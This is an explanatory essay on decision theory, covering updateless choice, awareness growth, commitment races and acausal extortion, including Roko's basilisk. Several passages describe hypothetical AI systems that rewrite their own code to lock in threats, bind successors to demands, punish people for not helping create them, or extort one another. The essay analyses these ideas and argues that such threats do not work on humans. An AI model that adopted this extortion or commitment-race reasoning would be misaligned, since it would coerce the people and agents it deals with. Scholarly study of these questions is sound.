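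She could have avoided this with a policy of paying only until she found a mistake in her proof. But as with her plan for snow, a prior that is certain gives no weight to the case in which it is wrong, so a policy of always paying scores just as well. Even a small doubt would have made the first policy score higher. Wyeth hopes someone will find a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent knows a lot, but he doesn't know of one.

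Doubt doesn't help when depending on the information is itself a disadvantage. A bargainer who always makes the best reply to the other side's position lets the other side dictate her own. She might do better to set her demand without regard to their position or to anything she could work out about them by thinking. If Maya lets her acts depend on the digit, she can do better wherever knowing it is useful, but she loses the advantage of acting as a single agent with the Maya who would have found an even digit.

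When she can foresee both uses of a fact, she can have both advantages. If a quiz show will pay her $200 for the right answer, her policy can be to work out the digit, answer the question, and pay the stranger anyway. The trade-off remains because she usually can't foresee how a fact will matter. She can't avoid it by learning everything first and then deciding what to act on, because that decision would depend on what she had learned, and someone who predicted her could take advantage of it. If the decision didn't depend on what she had learned, she would be updateless.

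Defenders of updateless choice think this makes it sound as if the agent should fear knowledge. *Functional Decision Theory* says that its followers never give information a negative value. For them, learning something just means responding to it as one's earlier self would have wanted, so an agent has no reason to stay ignorant unless somebody is set on punishing her for what she knows. That seems right but incomplete. Maya can do the sum without fear, but she must still decide beforehand which of her acts may depend on the result, and she can get that wrong. Two agents with different priors may also decide this differently and end up with conflicting policies.

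One compromise is to be updateless about observations but to update on whatever one works out by reasoning. Maya would then pay when the stranger tosses a coin and refuse when he uses pi. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and she would lose only in games that depend on mathematics, which are probably rare. If she expected to play one, she could still bind herself in some other way.

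The two kinds of learning are hard to separate, though. If Maya looks up the digit in a printed table, she has presumably observed it, so she should pay. If she works it out on paper, she should refuse. It seems odd that $100 should depend on which she did. Supporters can accept this, since an agent's senses and her own calculations are at least different sources. A more practical worry is that other people may not adopt the same compromise. Someone who commits to a demand without working out how Maya will respond could have an advantage over her if she insists on thinking it through.

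Even if observing could be perfectly separated from calculating, the prior would still have to cover a great deal. Demski and Garrabrant say that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation the later self might face. Maya's prior included tails and could have included an even digit, but she couldn't have evaluated a policy for a possibility she had never thought of.

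## What if the agent learns of a possibility it had never considered?

Maya's January credences covered only one gang, which threatens owners who concede far more often than owners who refuse. Suppose that the people who come in March belong to a new gang, which threatens every café on the street every year, whatever policy the owner has. It had never occurred to Maya that such a gang might exist. If it had, and she had given it a credence of r, she would have worked out these yearly costs, in thousands of pounds:

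| Policy | Old gang | New gang | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 15 | 30 | 15 + 15r |
| Refuse | 10 | 100 | 10 + 90r |

Conceding is cheaper if r is above 1/15, but Maya had no value for r in January. She had considered snow before ruling it out, whereas she had never assigned any credence to the new gang. An updateless agent ranks policies by a sum over the possibilities in her prior, and Maya's sum has no term for the new gang. She could still follow her policy literally, since "refuse whoever asks" covers the new gang too, but she chose that policy with the old gang in mind.

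### Giving a credence to something new

Maya can't fill the gap by conditioning. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, explains why with an example. Someone who sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives has credences of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12, respectively, that her friend Jan belongs to each group. She then comes across the idea of a leftist for the first time. She was certain that Jan was one of the original three, and conditioning never removes a certainty, so it would leave no credence for "leftist".

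Awareness growth means coming to conceive of a new possibility, as opposed to learning which known possibility is true. Adding "leftist" to the list of possibilities is an expansion. Learning that there are two kinds of liberal is a refinement, because it divides a possibility already on the list.

Preparing for awareness growth is hard. As Pettigrew points out, once someone considers a specific way her awareness might grow, it has already grown in that way. Maya could have reserved some credence for "something I haven't thought of", which might have made her more cautious about sweeping vows. But she couldn't have said how bad the consequences of refusing would be in a case she was unable to describe. When the new gang arrived, she would still have had to decide how much of the reserved credence to assign to that possibility.

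Some philosophers think that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. On their view, Maya can ignore her old credences and work out from scratch what her evidence supports, though they disagree about how to do that. Everyone else needs a rule that connects the old credences with the new ones.

### Keeping the old ratios

The most popular rule is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires the ratio between the credences in any two old possibilities to stay the same when a new one is added. If Jan's friend gives "leftist" a credence of 1/5, the old credences shrink to 3/15, 2/15 and 7/15, still in the proportions 3 to 2 to 7. The rule is called "reverse" because Bayesian conditioning preserves ratios in the same way when evidence rules possibilities out. It doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility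 should get, so Maya couldn't have used it to find r.

Anna Mahtani's counterexample, which Pettigrew reports, concerns a guest in a friend's flat who hears singing in the shower. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or her friend Bob. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then she realizes there might be a second tenant. If she must keep the ratio between her credences in "Bob" and "a tenant" at one to one, she has to give zero credence to the singer being the second tenant.

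A defender could apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities on the old list, "Bob" and "the landlord", and not to "a tenant". Pettigrew has a counterexample to that version too. Someone gives liberal, centrist and conservative a probability of 1/3 each, learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and now gives each of the four groups 1/4. Liberals as a whole were as likely as conservatives and are now twice as likely. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable for someone who has no idea how common any of these views are. This example is less convincing than the singer in the shower, because learning that liberals can be subdivided isn't obviously a reason to expect more of them.

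Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of something can be evidence about the old possibilities. Maya, for example, was unsure whether the old gang threatened refusers often or rarely, and she had assumed it was behind every visit to a refuser in the city. Once she thinks of the new gang, she may suspect that it made some of those visits. That makes "rarely" more likely relative to "often", so the old ratio should change.

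Pettigrew also asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning can be extended to awareness growth. Of the six he examines, some place no limit on the new credences, some require only that the old credence be an average of the ones the person might move to, and some rule out any change to the old credences. He concludes that awareness growth is far less constrained than learning from evidence.

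On his view, a person's old credences have authority only while she still sees the world through them. Learning of a new possibility can make her stop seeing the world that way, typically because she realises she would have started with different credences if she had thought of it at the beginning. This usually affects only some of her credences. Learning about leftists may unsettle her opinion of Jan's politics, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos are left.

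She may also notice that her old credences expose her to a bad set of bets. With 1/3 on each of the three original views, she would pay £1 for a bet on each view that returns £3 if Jan holds it. If Jan holds any of the three, she breaks even, and if Jan is a leftist, she loses £3. Since she can lose but can't win, she has a reason to revise her credences, but the bets don't determine what the new ones should be. One sensible café owner might therefore settle on 0.05 for the new gang and another on 0.1, and only the second would regret having vowed to refuse.

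### Committing before thinking

Maya would have been less likely to overlook the new gang if she had thought for longer before adopting her policy. But agents who are competing to commit first can't always wait. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins because the other driver can see that she can no longer swerve.

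*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises from this game to agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. Whoever commits first can therefore control the others. Each would like to learn more before committing, and as a group they would be better off if they all did, but each loses by waiting. A commitment influences another agent only if that agent learns of it before making its own, whichever commitment came first by the clock.

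In Kokotajlo's example of how this could go wrong, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but have different standards for what counts as bullying. One uses John Nash's rule for fair division, and the other uses Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's. Suppose two neighbours have 100 litres of rainwater to share, and every litre they can store is worth the same to them, but the second neighbour's tank holds only 50. Nash's rule picks the division with the largest product of gains, which is 50 litres each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both the same fraction of the most they could have had, which is about 67 litres for the first and 33 for the second. If the first neighbour is committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the second to Nash's, they demand about 117 litres between them, and each thinks the other is a bully. This can happen even if neither is greedy, because it may never have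 occurred to them that someone could sincerely hold a different standard.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler case in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late.

Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make this mistake, because the pressure to commit early makes agents commit while they still know too little. To the objection that ruinous fights are rare among people, he answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. He isn't certain that the problem is big. But he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to really commit himself.

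There may be less need to hurry than this suggests. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposes that each party refuse to look at the other's commitment until it has made its own. Each can then think for as long as it likes before committing. The post's author soon found a possible flaw. An agent would gain by adding an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to anyone who became immovable without foreseeing the exception. If agents generally added it, they would again benefit from being immovable, and the race might resume.

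### Alice and the driver who always dares

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an agent should do if she makes a commitment early and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed it. They have in mind early AI systems caught in a commitment race, but their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first and foresees Alice's policy perfectly. Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and nothing if she dares when the predictor swerves.

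An ordinary predictor dares if he foresees that Alice would swerve in response, and swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. This is the only kind of predictor Alice has thought of, so she adopts the policy of always daring and expects him to swerve. He dares. It now occurs to her that there might be predictors who dare whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", but such a predictor could be quite rational. He might have unusual preferences, or have bound himself to some principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. If p is the credence she should have given this type at the start, her two main policies compare as follows:

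| Policy | Ordinary predictor | Predictor who always dares | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If Alice is *closed-minded*, she ignores her discovery and dares as planned. This is dynamically consistent, but it seems a poor way to treat such an important discovery. Ignoring a discovery also isn't always possible, since an agent might discover a rule that forbids the act her plan requires.

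If she is *open-minded*, she asks what she should have committed to, had she thought of both types at the start. She revises her prior to include the new type, then follows the best policy by that prior among those she has not already broken. She therefore swerves if p is above 1/10. For example, if she would have considered the two types equally likely, she swerves because always daring has an expected value of −5.

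Being open-minded differs from updating on what the predictor did. With his car coming straight at her, an updateful Alice would swerve whatever the value of p, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. An open-minded Alice for whom p is 0.05 would dare, because −0.5 is better than −1 when judged from the start. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the oncoming car means that she is about to crash, but she would dare anyway.

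In practice the two are harder to keep apart, because Alice thought of the second type only when she saw the predictor dare. She has to estimate p as though she hadn't seen the dare, and hindsight will probably push her estimate up. Statisticians who add hypotheses partway through an investigation have a related problem. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed a method for adding them called open-minded Bayesianism, and Macé and colleagues take their term from it. Under standard assumptions, an investigator who conditions on enough data will come to agree with the true hypothesis if it was on her list. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses this guarantee, and proposed a version that preserves a form of it.

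### Exploiting an open mind

An ordinary predictor can take advantage of open-mindedness. To describe how, Macé and colleagues borrow a framework from the economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, in which a game consists of several trees instead of one. Schipper (2023) explains in *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* that a player's information then determines both which trees she is aware of and where in a tree she might be. Alice starts with a small tree that contains only ordinary predictors, and seeing a dare makes her aware of a larger tree.

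The predictor knows the larger tree from the beginning, so he can foresee what Alice will do after a discovery that she can't foresee. Suppose p is above 1/10. An ordinary predictor knows that if he dares, Alice will think of the other type and swerve, so he dares and she loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best move can make her aware of something, after which the policy she considers best does worse against that adversary than her earlier policy would have. They show that an agent cannot, in general, both avoid this and always follow the policy that is best ex ante by her revised prior. When p is 1/2, for example, Alice's only unexploitable policy is to dare throughout, which is worth −5, while the best policy is worth −1. Both types have made the same move, so she can't tell which she is facing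 and can't dare against one and swerve against the other.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two kinds of open-minded agent. An *ex ante optimal* agent adopts the policy that is best by her revised prior whenever her awareness grows. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless the revision would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery. They prefer the first kind because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. When p is 1/2, the unexploitable Alice gives up 4 on average so that ordinary predictors can't take 1 from her. This is a strong argument for the first kind if Alice can trust her estimate of p.

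They allow that an agent might at some point do better to become closed-minded, if other agents could read a fixed policy more easily or if she expected to acquire beliefs that she now rejects. But closed-mindedness can also help an exploiter. Suppose Alice is so afraid of a fight that she vows to accept any offer above 20 per cent of what she and Bob are dividing. She then learns that she could reject unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If she ignores the discovery, Bob can go on offering her 21 per cent.

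The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions getting AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory as a possible addition to the Center's other work on preventing conflict.

### When a threatener supplies the idea

The main objection to open-mindedness is that threateners will influence which possibilities their targets become aware of. Someone can act outrageously to show that outrageous people exist. If the target then gives such people substantial weight in her prior, her best policy may be to give in. Threateners would race to introduce these possibilities, much as they race to commit. The old gang could try this on Maya by visiting her and behaving exactly as the new gang would. If she decided that r should have been above 1/15 all along, she would pay.

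Macé and colleagues accept that Alice will sometimes be exploited. She has to tolerate this if she endorses her revised prior and won't follow a policy that is worse by its standards. She is also no worse off than if she had known everything from the start, because she would then have chosen to swerve and ordinary predictors would still have dared. Defenders of open-mindedness add that it gives other people a reason to raise only possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway. A stunt can also reveal a new possibility only once. If a second threatener behaves in the same way, Alice gets more evidence but no new idea, and the evidence doesn't change her prior.

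This reply is sound but incomplete, because a threatener chooses which ideas to supply. The gang will make sure that Maya thinks of gangs that visit everyone. It won't mention gangs that threaten everyone but don't carry out their threats, although she would have wanted to consider them too. This selection can mislead her even if each idea deserves a place in her prior. A man shouting in her café may also lead her to set r higher than she would have on a quiet afternoon in January.

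*Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), an economics paper, describes procedures for a friendlier setting. People report what they want to a mediator, who then makes all of them aware of everything any of them was aware of. They can then add detail to their reports before the outcome is settled. One round of reports isn't enough to guarantee an efficient result. Pooling ideas should make it harder for one party to choose what the others think about, but it requires a mediator, and Maya and the gang don't have one.

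### What if the prior itself is wrong?

A prior can go wrong even if it leaves out no possibilities. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, defends open-mindedness on the broader ground that updateless decision theory (UDT) can prevent an agent from learning. He begins with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the stranger returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the prize would have been $10,000 a week. An updateless agent pays forever, because each payment is as good as the first according to her prior. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week. A commenter replied that this is no different from a single demand for payment in instalments, and Demski conceded that the story mostly persuades people who already agree with him.

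He puts more weight on another case. Suppose an agent initially thinks she is equally likely to find herself on Earth or in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone who *would* have been updateful on Earth. She finds herself on Earth. An updateful agent would now disregard the lizards, but an updateless one still counts their rewards, and if these are large enough, she refuses to pay the stranger even once. Agents who know little need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior is likely to include many such worlds.

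Some commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that this is a special problem for updateless agents, since an ordinary agent might also believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. They added that a sensible prior would give such gods and lizards very little weight, and that other worlds might punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel out and thinks an updateless agent has to worry about the lizards as well as the god.

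He used another example to show when updateless agents can learn. An agent thinks it equally likely that rainbows or puppies are what is truly valuable, and she will find out before she fills her world with one or the other. Rainbows would be worth 100 and puppies 90. In one version, what she makes matters only if it is valuable in the world where she makes it. In the other, if rainbows are truly valuable, then the rainbows she would have made in the puppy world count as well, and likewise for puppies. Her policies have these expected values:

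| Policy | Only her own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

An updateless agent follows the evidence in the first version, but in the second she makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours" and thinks they are hard to keep out of a broad prior.

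As one remedy, Demski considers letting the prior lag behind the agent's knowledge. For example, she might judge policies by everything she had learned up to a year ago. She would pay the stranger at first, then stop once her prior included the result of the coin toss. Demski calls this condition Eventual Learning and uses it to show what updateless choice can lack, without insisting on it as a rule of rationality. It brings back some dynamic inconsistency, because she would sometimes want to bind herself before her prior changed.

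He also describes a bargain between the agent who would have won the toss and the one who lost it. Suppose each has $500, the stranger will come five times, and the two agents choose the number of payments by Nash's rule. If the loser pays twice, she ends up with $300 and the winner with $20,500, and the product of these amounts, 6.15 million, is the highest available. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero because the loser has nothing left. So she pays twice and then stops. Demski admits that this is only a sketch. The loser gains nothing from this bargain, so it would have to be part of a larger one that also benefited her.

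Demski's best argument is about who decides which prior is right. In his example, people can build an AI system with exactly the right values and only have to give it a prior. They would like to use their own, but they have two candidate descriptions of it and can't tell which is accurate. The system could find out. If it stayed updateless about the question and gave each candidate equal weight, the result might be catastrophic, so they would surely want it to learn which one is accurate. Demski thinks people are in much the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. The original proposal for open-mindedness also allows an agent to revise her prior after reflecting on how to set one, even if she hasn't thought of a new possibility.

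This makes it hard to defend closed-mindedness as a general rule. But Demski has no exact test for whether an agent has found a mistake in her prior or has only learned how things turned out. Maya needs such a test in March, because if she decides that r should have been 0.1, she may have corrected an oversight, or she may have let the gang's visit count as evidence after all. She could ask a café owner in another city, who has heard of both gangs but not of the visit, what credence would have been reasonable in January.

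## Do threats that depend on acausal reasoning work on someone who may change their mind?

The gang has to visit Maya's café, or at least send word, before she can give in to its threat. An acausal threat is supposed to work without any message or contact. The target reasons that some distant or future agent would harm her unless she acted in a certain way, and that agent reasons about how she would respond. No such threat is known to have worked on anyone, and most people who have studied the idea think it can't work on human beings. They often add that one can simply resolve to ignore such threats, but that sounds like a weak defence for someone whose opinions about decision theory are still changing.

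### Where the idea came from

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. The forum's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* describes it. Yudkowsky had proposed that a future AI should pursue human goals in a way that left room for moral progress. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their spare income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would have made them give more, bringing the AI into existence sooner.

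Roko meant this as an objection to building that kind of AI. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, he told another user that he was on the side of "the mob with pitchforks". Other users rejected the argument. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made it famous. Outside writers took the ban as a sign that the forum's members believed Roko. Yudkowsky later explained that he had thought the argument was wrong but feared that some variant of it might work, and he saw no benefit in spreading it.

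The wiki page reduces the argument to two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice exists now, Bob will exist later, and Alice has an exact copy of Bob's source code. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him money and things she dislikes if she didn't. She can read this in his code, so she has a reason to leave the money before he exists. If Bob were a causal decision theorist, he would see that Alice's choice was already in the past and wouldn't use any resources to reward or punish her. She could read that in his code too. Bob has a reason to follow through only if he thinks his decision is linked to Alice's earlier model of him.

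### What would have to be true

Alice and Bob's situation is very unusual. For a threat like Bob's to work on a person, all of the following would have to hold:

- The target has a detailed model of one particular threatener.
- The threatener can tell that she has it.
- The threatener gains by carrying out the threat, and not merely by being feared.
- What the target does depends on whether the threatener would carry it out.

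Yudkowsky explained in 2014 why people don't meet these conditions. The most obvious obstacle is that punishing someone for a past decision uses resources and achieves nothing. He didn't think this settled the matter, because the same reasoning implies that two identical agents should betray each other, and many decision theorists reject it in that case. But agents who cooperate for acausal reasons need to know a great deal about each other. He thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

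He also pointed out that a threatener would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Some simple algebra shows why this matters. Let g be what the target's compliance is worth to the threatener, and c the cost of harming her if she refuses. Suppose she complies with probability q if the threat is genuine and with probability r if it is a bluff. A genuine threat is worth more than a bluff only if

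(q − r) · g > (1 − q) · c.

If the target can't tell a genuine threat from a bluff, q equals r and the left side is zero, so carrying out the threat is a pure waste.

A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in 2023, asked whether an AI might carry out threats anyway if doing so made people even slightly more likely to cooperate. A large enough g would make up for a small difference between q and r, but they can differ only if the target can detect what the threatener would do. Someone who imagines a future AI imagines the same thing whether or not that AI would follow through. Raemon says that vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI doesn't count as simulating one.

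Another common reply is that for any agent that might punish people for not helping it, one can imagine another that would punish them for giving in. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a post that dissents from the forum's consensus, attributes a version of this reply to a user called Interstice. It objects that agents able to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate, and that some demands are more likely than others because, for example, an AI would probably prefer to exist.

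The opposing demands may well not cancel exactly, but the objection doesn't show what anyone should do, since agents that cooperated could just as easily agree to leave people alone. A guess that one demand is slightly more likely than another is also much less informative than Alice's detailed knowledge of Bob. Yudkowsky's explanation is the stronger of the two because it would hold even with only one possible threatener.

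The dissenting author thinks less detail may be needed, because a person and a future AI could both follow the same simple argument and reach matching conclusions. A commenter suggested testing this by programming an agent that reasons its way to believing that someone is blackmailing it acausally, then checking whether each step was rational. That seems like the right test, because following the same general argument as someone else doesn't reveal whether they would act on it when bluffing was easier.

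### Three ways of changing one's mind

Suppose Maya once resolved to ignore all acausal threats. She has since read more decision theory and finds acausal reasoning more convincing. Whether she now has a reason to comply depends on which theory she accepts and what else she believes.

A causal reasoner considers what complying with a threat would cause. If the supposed threatener is somewhere her actions can't reach, complying achieves nothing. If the threatener is in her future, her actions could in principle affect how it treats her. But to have a reason to comply, she would have to believe that this agent will exist, that it will find out what she did, and that it will punish her even when it no longer gains anything by doing so. That is an ordinary prediction about the future, and she has no evidence for it.

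An evidential reasoner would comply with a threat only if complying were better news than refusing. To think so, she would have to believe that, given everything else she knows, people who comply fare better than people who refuse. Nobody has observed any cases from which she could learn this. Complying would also be evidence that people who think like her tend to comply, which is what would make them worth threatening. So refusing may be the better news even by her own standards.

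An updateless reasoner compares policies. For Maya's café, refusing was the better policy as long as the probability that the gang would threaten a refuser was below 0.15. Likewise, an updateless reasoner would favour complying with an acausal threat only if it believed that the threatened harm, multiplied by its probability under a policy of refusing, was greater than the expected loss from a policy of complying. The worse the harm, the lower the probability needed. But a threatener that gains nothing from refusers, and has to use resources to harm them, has a reason to leave them alone.

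Yudkowsky wrote in 2010 that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which one accepts beneficial acausal trades and ignores acausal blackmail, but he admitted that he couldn't yet prove it. *Roko's basilisk* notes that nobody has formally shown whether decision theories of this kind ever give in to blackmail, though their supporters expect them to refuse.

Maya would be most likely to comply if she came to believe that a distant agent could have acausal reasons to threaten her, but still responded to each supposed threat by asking what would be best now that it had been made. She would then be accepting only half of the acausal argument, because the reasoning that makes the threat seem possible also gives her a reason to have a policy of refusing it. Even if she overlooked that, changing her mind wouldn't give her a detailed model of any threatener, or give a threatener any reason to follow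 through.

### A letter about termites

In a well-known case called XOR blackmail, a change of theory does change what someone should pay. "XOR" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In the version Levinstein and Soares use, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then gets a letter from a predictor who is greedy but has a strong reputation for honesty. He writes that he has found out whether the rumour is true, and that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things holds. Either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay.

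An evidential reasoner pays. If she pays, the letter implies that her house is sound, and if she refuses, it implies that she has termites. She would much rather learn the first. But the payment does nothing to the termites, which were either there already or not. Suppose that her credence in termites was 0.1 before the letter came, and that the predictor is never wrong:

| Policy | Termites (0.1) | No termites (0.9) | Expected loss |
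|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100,000 |

Her policy affects when she gets a letter, but she has termites one time in ten either way. The policy of paying costs her an extra $900 on average. Causal decision theory also implies that she should refuse, because paying can't get rid of termites.

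In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky adds that the predictor can look for evidential reasoners whose buildings are sound and write only to them. Someone who refuses gets a letter only if she has termites, so for her it is a free warning. Yudkowsky also objects to calling this blackmail, because the predictor makes his money by choosing who gets which news. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

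Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that evidential reasoners will pay for better news even when nobody is predicting them. In their example, a prisoner's captors have tossed a coin and will free him if it landed heads and hurt him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that the light in any later round is also red. He forgets each round once it ends, and he knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

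If he doesn't pay, a red light means tails has a probability of 0.9. If he is someone who pays, red lights are more common and so are weaker evidence of tails, which puts his credence in tails between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying therefore looks like good news, although it can't affect the coin. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this calculation relies on a disputed view of how people should reason when they may have forgotten something. The termite letter doesn't depend on that view, but it needs a very good predictor.

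If Maya became an evidential reasoner, she might pay the man who sent the termite letter, even though she had once resolved not to. This is a real drawback of changing her mind. But she would be responding to an actual letter from someone with a record of telling the truth. An acausal threat involves no letter and no sender with such a record, so she would have no reliable statement linking her compliance to anything she cared about.

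### Believing a theory and acting on it

The predictor in the termite case needs to know what the woman will do when she reads the letter. Her views on decision theory matter to him only if they affect that. A philosopher who has defended evidential decision theory for years might throw the letter away, and a longtime critic of the theory might panic and pay. A reader of Raemon's post made the same point about acausal threats, noting that someone can understand a decision theory deeply without making decisions by it.

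Most people have never made a decision by working out what a distant agent would infer from it. An agent that predicted their behaviour from an argument they found convincing last week would usually be wrong. If DiGiovanni is right that people overestimate the power of their intentions, they probably overestimate the power of their doubts as well. If resolving to refuse a threat doesn't influence agents in the far future, briefly wondering whether to comply doesn't either.

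This also answers readers who fear that they learned the case for refusing too late, after they had already thought about the subject. The dissenting post is addressed partly to them. A predictor good enough to matter would forecast what a person finally does, including every change of mind along the way, so it would predict refusal from anyone who refuses in the end, no matter when she decided. An early resolution to refuse would not protect someone who was going to abandon it, just as Maya's plan to fill the tank was no use to a neighbour who could see that she wouldn't fill it.

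If Maya would comply with a threat, and someone could foresee this, her old resolution no longer protects her. But it only protected her before if there was a threatener that could model her and had something to gain by carrying out the threat. If there wasn't one, she was safe before she made the resolution and is still safe after dropping it, just like people who have never heard of decision theory.

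A resolution may still be useful for ordinary reasons. Like Holton's smoker at the party, someone who keeps returning to acausal threats may do better with a simple rule of not acting on such thoughts, because then she doesn't have to win the argument again every time. The rule doesn't have to be unbreakable, since nothing bad happens if she lapses.

### After more capable AI

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. In a comment on Raemon's post, he says he worries about what happens after advanced AI has been developed, whether or not it shares human values. The argument that such extortion fails depends on how little people know about the agents they imagine. AI systems might know much more about one another, perhaps by reading each other's code as Alice reads Bob's. Yudkowsky also thought that two AI agents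 might cooperate with confidence if they knew enough about each other and wanted to cooperate strongly enough.

A change of decision theory could matter a great deal between such agents. If one could verify that another had begun to give in to threats, it might have a reason to make some. Dai thinks that fully understanding the problem requires answering philosophical questions that people probably won't answer soon without help from a superintelligence. This difficulty is a good reason for researchers to be careful about how AI systems make decisions, but it doesn't weaken the case, which Dai accepts, that people themselves are safe from such threats.

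### Shared norms

Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that agents who can't communicate might deal with each other more efficiently by reasoning about what both would accept than by simulating each other to strike a bargain, which is how people usually imagine it. An argument about what both would accept can be short, whereas simulations take a lot of computation, especially when each contains a simulation of the other.

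He illustrates this with a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x mean that two groups both keep a certain norm, and write □x for "x can be proved". Suppose each group will keep the norm if it can prove that □x → x, in other words that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Together their rules give

□(□x → x) → x.

If x is true, then □x → x is also true, since any statement implies a true one. So if x can be proved, □x → x can be proved too, and x then follows by the groups' rules. This proves □x → x, which is the condition each group required for keeping the norm, so both keep it. Neither group had to simulate the other, but each had to know the other's rule.

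Critch also thinks it is a mistake to bargain with one party at a time when there may be very many, and better to ask what nearly all of them could agree to. He expects the answer to include respect for boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes, or a planet's consent before visiting it. A civilisation could help shape these norms by refusing kinds of trade it objected to. He also expects the norms to give newcomers time to think, since everyone would prefer norms they could discover in the time available. If so, an agent that is still changing its mind has less reason to rush into a commitment.

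Dai asked why one should expect norms at all, since civilisations might instead work out what they value and merge their utility functions. He added that many of the parties might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident and that didn't share their makers' values. Critch replied that merging is risky. The parties would have to decide how to combine their preferences, for instance by adding them or by multiplying them as Nash's rule does, and how to treat someone who had exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. He thinks they would need norms about boundaries before they could settle either question.

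Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he hasn't shown that boundaries would be central to them. Human ideas of decency may also reflect our own circumstances more than anything universal. Still, he gives a good reason not to analyze a threatener and its target in isolation. Any agent that made threats would have to consider how all the others would respond.

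### What helps people who worry about this

Some people have found the subject very distressing. Critch had heard of several for whom it was a mental health hazard, and he blames the habit of dwelling on the worst imaginable bargains. He believes the subject contains no powerful dangerous ideas that survive clear and careful thought. Raemon wrote in 2023 that about once a month LessWrong's moderators heard from a new user frightened of acausal extortion. Other members would explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered.

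Raemon came to think that more explanation seldom helps, because these users are often caught in anxiety that thinking about the subject prolongs. One reader, who had worried about acausal threats for about ten months, spent several days reading about them to confront the fear, but felt stuck and found that Critch's picture made them a bit scarier. Raemon also argues that studying the question further is a poor response, because if thinking about acausal threats were dangerous, one should stop, and if it isn't, worrying about them is mostly a waste of time.

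Raemon suggests finding something else interesting to think about, getting enough sleep, spending time with friends, and exercising, even if only by taking a ten-minute walk. It may help to ask a friend to take the worry seriously for one or two conversations, preferably face to face or by video, with the aim of moving on afterwards. He also recommends therapy or a self-help book on cognitive behavioural therapy, and one of his readers adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade. He suggests that anyone with persistent, intrusive thoughts about it consider asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression, which he guesses is relevant for more than 30 per cent of people who have been anxious about the subject for over a month.

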